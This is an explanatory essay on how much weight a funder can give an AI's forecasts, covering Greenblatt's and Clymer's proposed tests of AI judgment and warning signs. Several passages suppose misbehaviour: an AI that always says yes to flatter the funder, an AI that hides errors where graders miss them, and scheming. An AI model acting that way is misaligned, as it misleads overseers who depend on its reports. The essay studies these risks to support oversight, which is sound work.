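The AI's yes changes the decision only when the benefit is $2 million. Any chance of transfer above about 13% is then enough to change it, so the funder doesn't need to settle whether the chance is 30% or 50%. With the smaller benefit, the chance would have to be above 67%. Calculating the chance of transfer that the decision requires is usually easier than choosing a chance first.

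A pilot is worthwhile whether the AI says yes or no, because the programme still has a 21% chance after a no. The funder can stop after the pilot, so a mistake costs less and the AI's reliability matters less. Throwing away the samples can't be undone, and a no wouldn't justify it. Even if the AI's forecasting skill were certain to carry over to this question, a no would only lower the chance to 10%, far above the 1% below which the samples aren't worth keeping.

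*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower the probability that should prompt action. It also argues that people managing risks often have to rely on rough expert judgments. Engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large trials to draw on. One objection is that this reasoning would rule out almost anything that someone claimed could cause a big enough disaster, however unlikely the disaster was. The paper replies that the probabilities people give for disasters caused by AI are far from tiny.

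Donors also need to know what difference their money makes. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes how a FutureSearch employee asked the company's AI in July 2026 to forecast the results of 18 real funding proposals with no donation, a partial donation and a full donation. The AI gave one campaign group a 39% chance of reaching its target without the donation and a 70% chance with it. The donor will see at most one of these futures, so nobody can score the 31-point difference. If a donor would otherwise have guessed 10 points, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI's skill extends to such differences, they should expect a difference of about 18 points.

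### Deferring to AIs on work that is hard to check

In February 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered a much larger version of the funder's problem. He asked when people could let AIs do nearly all the work of making later AIs safe, including strategic decisions that nobody can check in time. He assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming (an AI secretly working towards its own goals) and other reasons an AI might behave differently in tests.

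Given that assumption, he would test the AI's judgment in similar fields where people can check the answers. For example, developers could keep an area of physics out of the training data and see whether the AI makes sensible progress in it. They could also ask it to reproduce research that an institute never published. Forecasting is useful here if the developers haven't trained the AI on it. They could give the AI plenty of resources and see whether it finds good methods, combines evidence sensibly and tries to be accurate.

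These experiments can also compare habits of judgment, such as reasoning by analogy. Researchers can give copies of an AI different habits and the same limited information, then see which copies predict best. Historians can't easily tell whether people who reason by analogy make better predictions, because few of them left scored forecasts. Greenblatt concedes that it may be hard to find settings similar enough to the real questions.

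He would then chart how well the AI behaves as tasks become harder to check. Developers would vary how carefully people supervise its training and how long the tasks take. Suppose they choose a training method using graders who spend an hour on each report and approve 90% of them. If experts who spend a week on each report find only 65% sound, the graders approved some reports because they missed errors. If more careful grading during training hardly changes what the experts find, that is some reason to expect good work on tasks the experts can't check. Greenblatt doubts that the results will form a clean curve. Applying a curve to the cancelled programme would also mean extrapolating beyond the tasks that were checked.

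People can hand work over to an AI in stages. They could rely on it for research but keep strategic decisions for themselves until they have better evidence. The funder could similarly let the AI estimate costs and summarise files, while giving less weight to its view of what would have happened. Greenblatt also thinks a possible failure needn't delay deference much if people are confident they would detect it before it did serious harm.

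He compares deference with the alternatives, so deferring to a risky AI might still be the best choice if waiting is more dangerous. But he says he is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that deference would go well. His tests would improve the funder's estimate of transfer, but the funder would still need to use its own judgment.

### Forecasts and discoveries from a held-out period

Josh Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research* (2025) proposes training an AI to improve its beliefs by rewarding it for updating sensibly on evidence and noticing important uncertainties. Developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. To test the result, they might withhold all data from after 2020 and see whether the AI forecasts later events better than people can and makes the key discoveries of those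 years on its own.

This test has the advantage of depending less on graders' opinions than Greenblatt's broader programme does, because events and later research supply the answers. But most discoveries that people now recognise as important are ones that someone could confirm, so an AI could rediscover all of them and still be poor at questions nobody can settle. Greenblatt's tests of strategic and conceptual judgment come closer to such questions, but they rely more on human opinion.

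Clymer's standard is that the AI should reach better conclusions than people would without it, which is easier than being right. Critics replied that the danger is work with subtle faults that people mistake for quality. One critic added that an AI may be able to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, unless developers severely restrict what it knows.

Clymer, like Greenblatt, accepts that his plan fails if the AI is seriously misaligned. The funder's example illustrates why. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of passing the held-out test if its skill transfers and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A pass then raises the chance that its skill transfers from 40% to 67%, and the chance that the cancelled programme would have succeeded from 41% to 50%.

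The calculation should also include the 10% chance that the AI always says yes to the funder. If such an AI is capable enough to have a 90% chance of passing, a pass raises the chance that the AI always says yes from 10% to 15%. The chance of transfer after a pass is 60%, but the programme's chance of success rises only to 45%. Neither harder tests of the same kind nor a longer forecasting record would remove this problem.

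### Signs that the weight was too high

Some warning signs are visible without knowing any outcomes. If about 30% of the funder's claims are true, a skilled AI should say yes to about 38% of them, while random guessing would produce a yes 50% of the time. An AI that says yes to 70 claims out of 100 is probably telling the funder what the funder wants to hear, unless the 30% estimate is badly wrong. It is also a bad sign if a new version of the AI reverses the answer without new evidence.

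Related questions that resolve can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the AI also answered ten questions about whether other laboratories would get the same method to work, and got five right. Coin tosses are about nine times as likely to produce that result as an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the ten questions are independent and require the same skill as the question about the cancelled programme, the chance of transfer falls from 40% to 7%, and the programme's chance of success returns to 32%.

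The funder should also pay an expert to spend a week checking a few of the AI's reports, chosen at random. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that training an AI to win human approval concentrates its errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. If the expert finds serious mistakes that the funder's staff missed, the reports the expert didn't check probably contain such mistakes too.

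A rise in the funder's own confidence can also be a warning. Suppose it has raised its estimate of the chance of transfer from 40% to 70% over a year in which no related question resolved and nobody ran a new test. The most likely explanation is that the AI kept agreeing with the funder.
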